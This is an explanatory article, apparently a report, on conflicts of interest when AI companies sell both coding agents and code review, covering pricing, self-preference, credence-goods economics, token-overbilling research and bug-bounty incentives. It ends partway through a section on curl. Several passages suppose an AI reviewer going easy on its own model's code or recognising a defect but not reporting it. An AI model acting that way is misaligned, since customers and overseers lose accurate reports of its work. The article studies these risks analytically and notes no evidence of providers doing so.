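# Conflicts of interest when one AI provider both creates and audits the work

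## How one company comes to write the work and check it

Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub, Google and SpaceX now each sell both artificial intelligence (AI) models that write software and AI products that look for mistakes in software. A customer can therefore buy code and the inspection of that code from the same company, and sometimes the same model does both. Accountants have long had rules against auditing books they kept themselves, and whether similar rules make sense for AI is an open question. The question could come up for any text that a model produces, such as a contract or a financial summary, but the products for code are the furthest along, and people have measured them the most.

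### From prompt to merge

A coding agent is a language model with direct access to a programmer's working files, unlike a chatbot, which gives the user code to copy. Engadget's *How to use SpaceXAI's Grok Build* defines an agent as something that can read and write the files itself, run commands and assess the changes.

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks the agent to let customers pay in Japanese yen as well as in dollars. The agent searches the shop's repository (the store of all its code), opens the payment files, writes the new lines and a few tests, runs the tests and corrects whatever fails. Many payment systems require amounts in the currency's smallest unit, so the existing code multiplies dollar prices by 100 and sends $19.99 as 1999. The agent mistakenly does the same for yen, which has no cents, so a customer who buys something for ¥2,000 will pay ¥200,000. The agent's tests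 pass because they check for the same multiplication.

The live shop has not changed yet. The agent or the developer submits the new code as a pull request, a proposal that shows every added and deleted line. The usual rule is that colleagues must approve the request before the code goes into production (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Programmers call the final acceptance a merge.

Automated review happens between the request and the approval. Anthropic says that in its own product, Code Review, several agents read the changed lines and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step checks each suspected problem against what the code does, to remove false alarms. The system then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining problems by severity and posts comments on the relevant lines, on average after 20 minutes. The developer fixes the code by hand or asks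 the agent to do it, then pushes (uploads) the new version, which can trigger another review. Code Review neither approves nor blocks a merge, although a team can write its own rule to block merges based on the severity counts.

A human still decides whether to approve the code, but may not read it closely. When Anthropic launched its review tool, it reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that code output per engineer had grown 200 percent in a year, and that customers complained of pull requests getting "skims rather than deep reads". The share of Anthropic's own pull requests that drew substantive review comments rose from 16 percent before it used the tool internally to 54 percent afterwards. Those percentages count comments, not defects, but they explain the market for automated review. Faster writing created a backlog of code to review, and the companies that had sped up the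 writing offered to clear it. If the approving colleague only skims the code, a defect that the automated review misses will probably ship.

### What the providers sell, and how they charge

Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code, and charges separately for checking pull requests. It launched Code Review in March 2026 as a preview for Team and Enterprise customers. It put the average cost at $15 to $25 per review, and its documentation gave the same range in October. The charge depends on the number of tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes, so a long pull request costs more than a short one. Customers pay this on top of their subscription, and a team that wants a new review after every push pays each time. Anthropic also offers a deeper on-demand review called ultrareview. In November 2026, it listed the typical price as $5 to $25, also on top of the subscription.

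GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that hosts code for much of the industry, sells Copilot, which writes code and reviews it. Copilot can review pull requests that its own agent wrote, just as it can any others. Customers can have it write code with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Moonshot, or with Microsoft's own. They do not choose the model for a review, which GitHub selects automatically and does not disclose. All Copilot plans moved to usage-based billing on June 1, 2026 (GitHub, 2026), and customers now pay for a review's tokens and for its minutes on GitHub Actions, the service that supplies the computing. GitHub's *How model pricing works* estimates that the tokens for an average review cost about $0.25 at the lowest effort level, $1.50 at the middle one and $10 at the highest.

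Cursor was an independent maker of a code editor until August 2026, when SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, bought it. The product was renamed Grok Build on November 30, according to Faisal's *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (2026), and still works with other developers' models. Its terminal tool supports models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models, which anybody can download, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The same article says OpenAI has let access to its models continue past a planned cutoff of November 12, with no new end date. In May 2026, Cursor announced that its reviewer, Bugbot, would switch from a per-user fee to usage-based billing, at an average of $1.00 to $1.50 per run, according to the company's *Bugbot usage-based billing*.

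OpenAI includes code review in its coding agent, Codex. In May 2026, the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan included automatic code review, with a limit of 20 to 50 reviews in any five hours, according to OpenAI's *Codex Pricing*. Business customers on standard seats also have an included allowance, and once they use it up they can pay by the token in credits. OpenAI noted in the rates it published for them in November 2026 that "Code review uses GPT-5.3-Codex." The same customers can write their code with the much newer GPT-6.2 Astra, whose output costs nearly three times as many credits per token.

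Google sells its assistant, Gemini Code Assist, as a fixed-price subscription with a licence for each user, according to Google's *Quotas and pricing*. The assistant's reviewer for GitHub had a consumer version and an enterprise version. Google closed the consumer version on July 17, 2026, as it had announced in *Sunset of the Consumer version of Gemini Code Assist on GitHub* (2026). The enterprise version is still available as a preview, with a quota of at least 100 pull requests a day, which Google counts separately from other use of the assistant, according to its *Quotas and limits*.

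Specialist review companies compete with all of these. One of them, CodeAnt AI, advertises unlimited reviews for a flat $24 per user per month.

At these rates, a team of ten that opens 200 pull requests a month and has each one reviewed once would pay $3,000 to $5,000 a month for Anthropic's Code Review, about $300 plus Actions minutes for Copilot at the middle effort level, $200 to $300 for Bugbot and $240 for CodeAnt. The reviews differ in depth, so these totals don't show which is the best value. The unit of billing does affect what each seller stands to gain from another review.

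### Defects found and defects missed

Reviews are often judged by their recall and their false positives. Recall is the share of the real defects that the review finds, and a false positive is something reported as a defect that isn't one. Suppose the yen change contains five real defects and the reviewer posts four comments. Three describe real defects, and the fourth objects to a line that works correctly. The review's recall is three out of five, or 60 percent, and it has one false positive.

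Developers notice false positives because they have to read and dismiss each one, but the two missed defects go unnoticed until a customer complains. To measure recall, a tester needs changes whose defects are already known.

Vendors mostly publish figures about the comments their products post. Anthropic reported that its engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of Code Review's findings as incorrect. That is a low false-positive rate, assuming the engineers checked the findings they left unmarked, but recall could still be almost anything. Cursor (2026) reported that developers resolve 80 percent of the bugs Bugbot identifies by the time they merge, which also leaves out the bugs it missed. The same announcement said that Bugbot's high-effort setting found 35 percent more bugs than the default in Cursor's internal runs. If those extra bugs were real and the code was the same, the default setting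 finds at most roughly 74 percent of the bugs (1/1.35), and less if the high-effort setting also misses some.

### Company, model and session

People who worry about "the same provider" checking its own work may mean that one company sells both services, that one model does both jobs, or that both jobs happen in one conversation. The following terms distinguish these cases. The author model is the model that produced the work under review, and the reviewer is the model or product that looks for defects in it. A reviewer has company independence if its seller has no financial stake in the author model, and model independence if it runs on a different underlying model. Same-model review is review by the model that wrote the work, in any session, and cross-model review is review by a different model, usually from another developer.

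The session matters because a language model works from the text in its context window. In the session where the agent wrote the yen code, that text includes the developer's request, the agent's plan and its reasons for each choice. A review in a new session without access to any of this text is a fresh-context review. Anthropic's Claude Code has a command for reviewing changes on the developer's machine. Until version 2.1.218, that review ran inside the developer's conversation, but it now normally runs in the background with a separate context window. A separate window gives a fresh context only if the software does not copy the earlier conversation into it. Claude can also start this review without the developer typing the command, and can apply the fixes if the right option is set.

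The table shows how company, model and session come apart. The pairings are illustrations, though each uses products of a kind already on sale.

| Who writes the code | Who reviews it | Same company? | Same model? | Same session? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, in Claude Code | Claude, later in the same conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude, in Claude Code | The same Claude model in a new session | Yes | Yes | No |
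| GPT-6.2 Sol, in Codex | Codex code review, on GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | No | No |
| A Claude model, in Copilot | Copilot code review | Yes, GitHub sells both | Undisclosed | No |
| Claude, in Claude Code | An independent company's product, on the same Claude model | No | Yes | No |
| Claude, in Claude Code | Codex code review | No | No | No |

The arrangement most likely to mislead a buyer is an independent review company running the same model that wrote the code. Review products often let customers pick the model. In a post about costs on Cursor's forum, titled *BugBot*, one customer describes switching the reviewer among several models. A customer who happens to pick the model that wrote the code is paying a different company for a review by that same model. The review company is also a little less independent than it looks, since it has to pay the model's developer for access.

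A buyer of Copilot knows that GitHub sells both the code writing and the code review, but cannot find out whether the same model does both.

"Same model" is also more a matter of degree than the table suggests. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6.2 Sol are different models, but they come from one developer and may well share training data and methods. CodeAnt AI, which competes with Anthropic, calls the problem of AI reviewing AI-written code "architecturally real but partially mitigated by the multi-agent design" of Code Review. Having each agent look for a different class of bug probably helps, but if all the agents run on the model that wrote the code, it is still same-model review.

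### Three problems

A provider that sells both the author model and the reviewer has a financial interest in how the author model looks to customers and in how much reviewing they buy. These two interests can conflict.

Two copies of the same model are prone to the same errors. In the yen code, the author model multiplied by 100 because nearly all the payment code in its training data does so. A second copy reviewing that line has the same training, so it may well pass over the line as normal even if it doesn't know who wrote it. The result is a shared miss, a defect that the author model introduces and the reviewer fails to flag. Paying for a second review by the same model may not help much, because the third copy has the same gap.

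An AI reviewer can be lenient toward its own work because the same model wrote it or because the review happens in the same session. Researchers call a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others "self-preference". Reviewing in the original session adds another source of leniency, because the reviewer has just read an argument for why the code is right.

Shared errors and leniency can occur without bad faith. A company could want every defect found, forgo all profit on its reviews and still sell a reviewer that misses the yen bug. Switching to an independent seller therefore removes the financial stake but not the shared errors, if the new seller runs the same model. A company that reviews one of its models with a quite different one may remove some of the shared errors, but it keeps its financial stake.

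## What a provider gains or loses from defects in its own work

Economists studied this kind of conflict long before AI companies faced it. Mechanics, dentists and surgeons diagnose a problem and then sell the repair or treatment, and few of their customers can check the diagnosis or the work.

### Credence goods

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good" for a service whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge, even after buying it. Shoppers can inspect a coat before they pay and judge a wine once they drink it, but a driver whose car runs again after a repair still doesn't know whether it needed a new engine or a litre of oil.

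Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, built a simple model of such markets. The customer has either a minor problem or a major one and does not know which. A cheap treatment cures only the minor problem, while an expensive treatment cures both. The seller learns which problem it is from the diagnosis and can then cheat in three ways. Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment to a customer with the major problem. Overtreatment means giving the expensive treatment to a customer with the minor problem. Overcharging means giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one. Some real sellers do seem to take advantage. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations.

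Two conditions limit the cheating. Under liability, the garage cannot leave a major problem unfixed, which rules out undertreatment. But when a car needs only oil, the garage can still add oil and charge for a new engine. Under verifiability, the customer can see and prove which treatment the garage carried out, for instance by asking for the old parts. That rules out overcharging, but the garage can still choose the wrong treatment, and it will favor the one with the higher profit margin. If it earns $500 on an engine and $50 on an oil change, it will sell every customer an engine. Unless the margins are equal, it has a reason to misdiagnose.

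In the model, either liability or verifiability is enough to keep sellers honest if customers are alike and stay with the seller who diagnosed them. Customers who know the garage's costs can tell from its price list which job it would rather sell, so garages with unequal margins lose business. Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit that this is a lot for customers to know. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2009) tested the theory in an experiment with 936 participants and found that liability made a crucial difference and verifiability only a minor one. *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability* (Li, Ouyang and Zhang, 2023) found that even with both, some minor problems get major treatments when a seller's cost for a major repair may be high or low.

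Code and code review can both go wrong in these ways:

| | Writing the code | Reviewing the code |
|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | The agent skips a check that the change needed, and the yen shop overcharges its customers | A quick pass over the payment code misses the yen defect |
| Overtreatment | The agent reasons at length about the colour of a button | The customer pays for a high-effort review of a corrected spelling mistake |
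| Overcharging | The bill includes tokens that the model never generated | The customer pays for a deep review and gets a shallow one |

Code is harder to judge than a car repair in one respect, because defective code often runs perfectly well. A driver whose mechanic did too little finds out when the car still won't start. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that imports ordinary archive files correctly but lets a specially crafted one write outside its own folder. A customer who tests the import feature will be satisfied, and liability, such as a warranty on the code, only helps customers who eventually discover the defect. Customers also can't always verify what service they received. Copilot, for example, doesn't disclose which model it uses for reviews. An itemised bill shows how many tokens the customer is paying for, but not whether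 the work needed them.

Undertreatment can also bring an expert repeat business. *Doing Less for More* (2025), a model of customers who search among experts, allows that a customer whose problem persists may return to the same expert and buy again. An AI provider that sells both code and reviews could benefit in much the same way.

### What one defect is worth

In a hypothetical example, a provider sells code at a flat price per change, and 20 of every 100 changes contain a defect. The provider could cut that to 10 by spending $2 more on computing for each change. Better code would also bring it some goodwill, meaning future profit from customers who stay longer or buy more.

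If the provider sells only code, it spends the $2 when the goodwill is worth more than $2 per change. For every 100 changes, it spends $200 to prevent 10 defective ones.

Now suppose the provider also sells reviews, and each defective change leads to one extra review, typically a repeat review after the developer has fixed the code, which earns a $5 profit. Preventing 10 defective changes now costs the provider $50 in lost profit as well as the $200 in computing, so the goodwill has to be worth more than $2.50 per change.

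If the customer instead pays a flat fee for all reviews, and each review costs the provider $10, preventing the same 10 defects saves the provider $100. The provider then needs only $1 of goodwill per change.

In general, the provider pays for prevention if

goodwill per change > extra computing cost + (reduction in defect rate × profit on each review that a defect causes)

where the profit is negative if the provider bears the cost of the review. The two-revenue provider in the second case has a reason to tolerate defects that the other two lack, though most of its $2.50 threshold is still the cost of the computing.

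Actual plans can mix these cases. Codex includes an allowance for business customers, so a defect early in the month may cost OpenAI money, but the same defect may earn it money once the customer is buying credits.

The provider gains the $5 only if the defect leads to a review that the customer would not otherwise have bought. Many teams review every pull request once, whether or not it has defects. If the developer's fix doesn't trigger a second review, the provider earns the same on a clean change as on a defective one. A defect that the reviewer misses doesn't lead to a second review either, so this provider can profit only from defects that its reviewer catches. Payment per finding would tie its revenue more directly to those defects.

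Defects also affect total demand for reviews. If a provider's code almost never had defects, few customers would pay to have each change checked. Fear of bugs leads companies to buy security work, as the headline of The Information's *‘Nobody’s Ready’* suggests: "AI-Found Bugs Spark a Corporate Security Spending Spree". This extra demand could be worth more than the income from repeat reviews, but one provider can't easily capture it because worried customers can buy reviews elsewhere.

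### When customers pay for the code by the token

Under token billing, the customer pays for the extra computing. If the provider bills $3 for computing that costs it $2, preventing defects earns it $1 per change, even if it gains no goodwill.

But customers who pay by the token also pay the agent to repair its mistakes. If the provider earns a margin of $5 on each repair, on top of the $5 from the repeat review, every defect prevented costs it $10 in profit. With 10 fewer defects per 100 changes, it loses $1 per change and breaks even on prevention. If the margin on a repair were $15, prevention would also have to earn $1 of goodwill per change to break even. If repairs earned nothing, prevention would be profitable. The decision depends on whether prevention or repair has the better margin, much as the garage's choice depends on what it earns from oil and from engines.

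The customer sees a bill $3 higher per change. The benefit is harder to see because it consists of avoided repairs, reviews and accidents. A rival that skips the extra work can advertise a cheaper agent.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, analysed the choice between metered and fixed prices formally. In their model, either the company that owns the AI model or the cloud company that runs it chooses how many candidate answers to generate before delivering one. A metered price can make a larger number profitable, while a fixed price can favour a smaller one, depending on who bears the costs. More computing improves overall welfare only if a correct answer is worth more to the user than

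v* = (d·Δq⁻ + ℓ·Δτ + ΔC) / Δq⁺

Here Δq⁺ and Δq⁻ are the changes in the probability of a correct and of an incorrect answer, d is the user's loss from an incorrect answer, ℓ·Δτ is the cost of the longer wait, and ΔC is the cost of the additional computing. With the numbers above and no cost of waiting, the formula gives $20 − d. The extra $2 is therefore worth spending if the value of a correct change and the harm from a defective one together exceed $20. The total is almost certainly higher than that for payment code, but a provider that charges a flat price may still not spend the $2. A provider that bills by the token may do the extra work even for a throwaway script, where the total may not reach $20.

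Competition does not necessarily correct this. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a provider with two modes. The quick mode costs the provider $0.25 per query and is right 70 percent of the time, while the thorough mode costs $1 and is right 90 percent of the time. The provider charges 25 percent above cost, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. After paying, the user is $1.09 better off with the quick mode and $0.55 better off with the thorough one. The provider runs the thorough mode because it earns 25 cents per query on it, compared with 6 cents on the quick one. It keeps the customer because its rival's best offer is worth about $0.38 to the user. In experiments with open models, the researchers found that such markets could be up to 19 percent inefficient.

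Providers could also misreport the number of tokens. The same word can be split into tokens in different ways, so a provider whose model produced "Damascus" as two tokens could claim that it produced four. The customer sees only the text, which is identical either way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that inflates the count while keeping it plausible even to a customer who can see the model's probabilities for each token. With one small Llama model, the maximum overcharge ranged from 0.28 to 11.2 percent, depending on how freely the model could choose its words. The paper points out that competition can worsen the problem, because a dishonest provider can advertise a lower price per token and recover the difference by inflating the count. It proposes charging by the character instead, because customers can count characters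 themselves.

Outsiders can detect some of this. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, devised a statistical test that caught misreporting within about 70 answers, with less than a 5 percent chance of accusing an honest provider, but the auditor needs access to the model's token probabilities. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) examines a provider that makes its model ramble, so every billed token is real. All five methods it tested lengthened the output substantially and left the answers about as useful. Customers can check for this by adding their own request for a longer answer, which has less effect if the provider has already stretched the output.

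This research is the closest formal work on what an AI provider gains when the customer can't see how it produced the answer, but it does not cover a provider that profits from defects. The misreporting models hold the text fixed, and answer quality stays largely the same in the experiments with longer answers. Feng and Stiller count the harm from wrong answers, but in their model a wrong answer doesn't lead the customer to buy a second product from the same company. The studies show what a dishonest provider could do, but they contain no accusation against any actual provider.

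### Flaws that models write and then recognise

If a model can find flaws in its own code during a paid review, customers may wonder why it wrote them. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, April 2026) examined 3,500 programs that seven models had written in response to 500 security-sensitive prompts, and reported that 55.8 percent had at least one vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. In a separate test, the models did security reviews of vulnerable programs they had written, and recognised the problem in 70 of 89 cases, or 78.7 percent.

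These two percentages aren't directly comparable. The review test used only five models, including the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and an earlier set of 50 prompts, for which 64.8 percent of the programs were vulnerable. Every program in the test was flawed, so a model that called them all flawed would have scored 100 percent. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company whose analyser was used to classify programs as vulnerable. The analyser found a specific input that triggers the flaw in 1,055 of the 3,500 programs, about 30 percent, and relied on pattern matching for the rest. All 89 programs in the review test came from the better-supported group, those with a triggering input.

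Newer models still write insecure code. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues published results for six agents running on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3. Each agent received 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. The agents produced working code for 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4 to 25.1 percent, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. The researchers chose difficult cases, so everyday code is probably safer. They did not test whether the same models would have recognised the flaws in a review.

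A model may write bugs that it would catch in review because the customer didn't buy enough computing. In a review, the model rereads the finished code and looks only for bugs. A customer who wants a feature in two minutes for a dollar hasn't paid for that second reading, and always including it would make the provider's agent slower and more expensive. People also write bugs that they would spot in a colleague's code, because they are thinking about something else while writing.

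Computing can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues ran every model at its highest available reasoning effort and found that agents that took more turns did not write more secure code. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to build a web address from a name supplied by the user. Its reasoning included the fact that the characters # and ? would make the name invalid, but the check it then wrote didn't test for either. The model reread the draft and approved it.

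The other explanation is that providers neglect prevention. Han and colleagues scanned code while a model was writing it and inserted a short warning whenever the scanner detected a likely flaw. They tested this with two models on tasks where the unaided models tended to write vulnerable code. The share of attempts that ended in secure, working code rose from under 15 percent to between 72.8 and 98.1 percent, though the scanning rules were tuned to the test material. The method also used fewer tokens than repairing the code after the model had finished.

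*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that a general instruction in the prompt to follow security best practices substantially improved standalone server code from Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3. Blain and Noiseux had tried a similar instruction on older models, where it lowered the vulnerability rate by only 4 percentage points, to 60.8 percent, and had almost no effect on memory errors. The newer models may follow such instructions better, or the flaws in server code may be easier to avoid.

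The newer results suggest that neglect is the likelier explanation for flaws that a standing instruction or a fast scan would prevent, since a provider could add either at little cost. They don't settle what causes subtler flaws, which may need a separate and expensive search. Some flaws depend on a rule that the customer never stated, such as which employees may see which records. Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never got such cases right, and more computing or care won't reveal a rule that only the customer knows.

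Neglect of security also has an innocent cause. Customers notice whether code works, and most benchmarks measure this, so developers have good reason to train for it. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) similarly argues that models put function ahead of security, and describes a model that delivered insecure code with a comment warning that it was insecure.

No public evidence shows an AI provider making its code worse on purpose, or holding back a known improvement, in order to sell reviews. The experiments would produce much the same results whether a provider was acting in bad faith or had other priorities. Telling these apart would take internal records, such as ones showing that a company tested a cheap safeguard, found that it worked, and shelved it to protect review sales.

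### Competition, reputation and the providers' own code

A provider also has strong reasons to write good code. It competes for developers who can quickly try a rival's model. In Copilot or Grok Build, they can switch by choosing another model from a menu. Researchers publish comparisons, and Wu and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard. A company that became known for planting or tolerating bugs would lose far more than it earned from the extra reviews.

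Suppose that the provider in the earlier example earns $10 on each change when it pays for the extra computing. A provider that sells only code would earn $12 by skipping it, but would earn less overall if doing so drove away more than 17 percent of its business. For a provider that also sells reviews, the threshold is 20 percent. The review income therefore makes little difference here, and a provider that expects to lose a quarter of its customers over bad code will pay for prevention whether or not it sells reviews.

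Providers also depend on their own models to write code. If Anthropic's model wrote bad code, it would slow down the company's work and put its systems at risk. A bug that earns Anthropic a few dollars from a customer could take up many hours of an Anthropic engineer's time. This dependence is probably the best protection against a provider deliberately sabotaging its model, because the provider would have to maintain a separate, worse version for customers or suffer the damage itself. It protects customers less well against low default settings, because a provider can run its own agents at high effort, paying only the cost of the computing, and sell everyone else something more economical.

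Competition and reputation can discourage defects only if customers know whose code is worse. In the experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it didn't make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable for bad treatment. Letting sellers build a reputation also had little effect. Customers of AI providers can consult benchmarks, which the participants didn't have, but benchmarks don't measure how many defects an agent left in a particular customer's code.

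Many defects never get traced to a source. Suppose somebody discovers the yen error after eight months. By then two developers have edited the file, an agent running on another company's model has reorganised it, and the version history shows only the name of the employee who submitted each change. Nobody will cancel a contract over an error they can't trace to a provider. Old code can also influence new code. In experiments on existing C and C++ projects, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* found that every agent it tested wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. A team might blame its current agent for a bad habit picked up from its predecessor's code.

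Switching is also harder for a large company than for one developer. The company may have negotiated a discount for a year's use, completed a security assessment of the provider, connected the agent to its internal systems and written pages of instructions that work well with one model. It will put up with many bugs before it does all that again. If its agent and its reviewer come from the same provider, switching may also mean losing the only tool that was counting the bugs.

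Competition should therefore work best against defects that customers notice quickly and can blame on a particular model, such as a feature that crashes on the first day. It works less well against security flaws and rare errors, which are a large part of what people buy reviews to find.

### Microsoft and antivirus software

Microsoft faced a similar conflict in 2006, when it began selling Windows Live OneCare, a security subscription that cost $49.95 a year for up to three computers. Viruses and worms had spread through Windows for years, and other companies were already making good profits from selling protection. Critics objected that Microsoft was charging its customers for protection against weaknesses in its own product.

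Microsoft announced in 2008 that it would stop selling the OneCare subscription. It released a free replacement, Microsoft Security Essentials, in 2009 and built full antivirus protection into Windows 8 in 2012. Instead of selling protection separately, Microsoft now covered its cost with the price of Windows, much like the provider in the example whose flat fee includes reviews. Infected computers hurt Windows's reputation even when the user had caused the infection, and many people would not pay for antivirus software at all.

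There is little sign that Microsoft neglected Windows to help OneCare. It had made security a company-wide priority in 2002, and in 2004 it released a major update to Windows XP that turned on the firewall by default. Its rivals complained instead that Microsoft could use its control of Windows to push them out of the antivirus market.

Microsoft faced the conflict again with its business customers. By early 2023, the company was earning more than $20 billion a year from security products. That summer, hackers broke into the email accounts of US government officials through Microsoft's cloud service. The State Department noticed the breach because it paid for a premium licence with detailed activity logs, which cheaper licences lacked. After criticism, Microsoft agreed to give more customers the logs at no extra charge. A US government review board concluded in 2024 that the company's security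 culture was inadequate.

Microsoft had much more power over its customers than any AI provider has today, since most had no practical alternative to Windows. Yet it stopped charging consumers for antivirus software within about three years. Large organisations, which find it hardest to leave, were still paying extra for the logs in 2023.

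## Paying by the defect found

None of the providers described so far charges per defect found, but buyers of security work often pay that way. An AI company can also count findings when it trains a reviewer or chooses which version of a product to release. Under this arrangement, buyers don't pay for a search that finds nothing, but the finder benefits when there are more defects to report or when more things are counted as defects.

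### Rats in Hanoi, cobras in India

In 1902, the French authorities in Hanoi feared that rats from China would start an outbreak of bubonic plague. The city's new sewers had given the rats an ideal place to breed. The authorities hired rat catchers. According to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, they killed 20,114 rats on their busiest day. The rats bred faster than that, so the authorities offered the public a bounty. The historian Michael Vann, who spent about six years researching the episode, told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that officials didn't want people bringing thousands of dead rats to city hall. They asked for only the tails and paid about a penny for each.

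People turned in thousands of rat tails. After about three months, officials discovered live rats without tails just outside the city, and then farms in suburban villages where people were raising rats for the bounty. Traffickers were also bringing tails to Hanoi from all over northern Vietnam.

Economists usually tell this story about cobras. The British in Delhi supposedly paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the money, and when the payments stopped they let the snakes go. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) calls the story apocryphal. The Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian conservation group, searched newspapers and government records from the period for its article *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*. The bounties were real, and the Madras government paid for more than 1.25 million snakes in a single year. But the breeding appears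 only as an allegation, in an 1873 newspaper and later in officials' arguments against higher rewards, and the group found no record of a prosecution. Naturalists whom the Bombay government consulted in 1887 called the breeding "highly improbable". They thought the rumour came from people who collected wild snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched to claim the reward.

### When a defect is worth making

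Making a defect pays if

bounty > cost of making the defect + (chance of getting caught × penalty)

A pair of rats can produce 35 to 70 young a year and live on scraps, so at a cent a tail, a pair could bring in up to 70 cents a year. Breeding cobras was much less profitable. Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official at the India Office, wrote in 1891 that it "would never pay" because they took so long to grow. In Bengal in 1874, the reward was about a day's ordinary wages, so a breeder would have had to raise each snake for less than that to profit.

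Suppose a freelance developer's client pays $500 for every security flaw that anyone reports. Planting a flaw takes $20 worth of the developer's time, but if the client discovers the trick, the developer loses a $10,000 contract. With a 3 percent chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $300, so planting the flaw costs $320 on average and earns $500. At 5 percent, the expected penalty is $500, and the developer loses $20 on average. Even at 3 percent, the client could make the trick unprofitable by cutting the bounty to $300.

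A large AI provider paid for each defect it finds could plant defects for almost nothing, but it would lose far more than it gained if it were caught. Suppose it planted a million defects at a cent each and collected $1 for finding each one, for a profit of $990,000. If exposure would cost it $5 billion in lost business, the expected loss would exceed the profit once the chance of exposure passed about 0.02 percent. The real chance is probably far higher, because employees talk and computers keep logs.

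An anonymous bounty hunter has much less to lose. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the file-transfer program curl, tried banning people who sent in worthless AI-written reports. According to the Linux news site LWN, the bans did little good because a banned user can open a new account the next day.

### Four ways to collect more

Creating defects on purpose is the most blatant way to exploit a bounty. A developer who writes code to charge in yen could multiply the amounts by 100, wait a month and report the overcharge.

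A finder can also withhold a real defect until reporting it pays, as the egg collectors did. Suppose a tester notices a flaw two weeks before a release, and the bounty covers only released software. The tester can earn the bounty only by waiting until after the release to report the flaw, which exposes every customer who installs the software in the meantime.

The main deterrent to holding back a flaw is that somebody else may report it first. Curl stopped accepting security reports for the whole of July 2026, and its maintainers feared they would be overwhelmed when they reopened. They received seven reports in the first week after reopening, one of them a confirmed vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*). Curl was no longer paying for reports by then, so this doesn't show how people would behave if they were paid. A company's only reviewer has no rival who might report a flaw first.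 If it charges for each run, it could find five defects, report two now and report the other three next time.

Inflation means presenting a harmless bug as a serious flaw, or a non-bug as a bug. Higher severity usually means a higher bounty, and LWN quotes Stenberg as saying that "every report is labeled critical" for this reason. But inflation can also happen without a bounty. In 2026, someone outside the curl project examined its code with Anthropic's Mythos model and sent Stenberg a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Three were documented behaviour and one was an ordinary bug, according to SecurityWeek. The fifth was a real vulnerability of low severity.

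Anthropic's tools can also find serious problems. In September, an employee using the company's scanner for open-source software reported one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine.

Finders can also choose easy targets. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that whenever curl announces a set of fixes, many people now give the fixes to their AI models and ask for similar mistakes nearby. That search is useful, since fixes are often incomplete, but it draws attention to places that somebody has just examined. Suppose a model reviewing code can find ten missing input checks with the computing it would need to find one error by tracing a yen payment through six files. A finder paid per finding earns ten times as much from the input checks, even if the payment error would cost the shop more than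 all of them together.

### Findings that embarrass the reviewer's employer

A provider paid per defect can also have a reason to report too few. If its reviewer finds a critical flaw in code that its own model wrote, the customer learns that the reviewer can catch serious flaws and that the author model can produce them. A customer who sees many such findings may switch to another author model. Suppose that each serious finding earns the provider $5 but costs it an average of $8 in lost sales of the author model. The provider is then $3 better off each time such a finding goes unreported. It could reduce the number of reports without suppressing individual findings by raising the confidence the reviewer needs before it posts a comment, and it could truthfully explain that customers dislike false positives.

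The two pressures don't cancel out, because a bounty rewards the number of findings and embarrassment depends mostly on how serious they are. A provider that responded to both would sell a reviewer that posts a dozen comments about variable names and misses the yen error. The customer would see all those minor comments and conclude that the code was fundamentally sound.

No public evidence shows an AI provider doing this. It would be hard to spot, because a reviewer that recognises a defect but doesn't report it produces the same output as one that can't recognise it.

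### What AI-written reports did to bug bounties

Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting security flaws, have already shown what happens when AI makes reports easy to produce. Curl is the best-documented case, and its maintainers publish their figures. It has perhaps thirty billion installations, according to Stenberg in *The pressure*.

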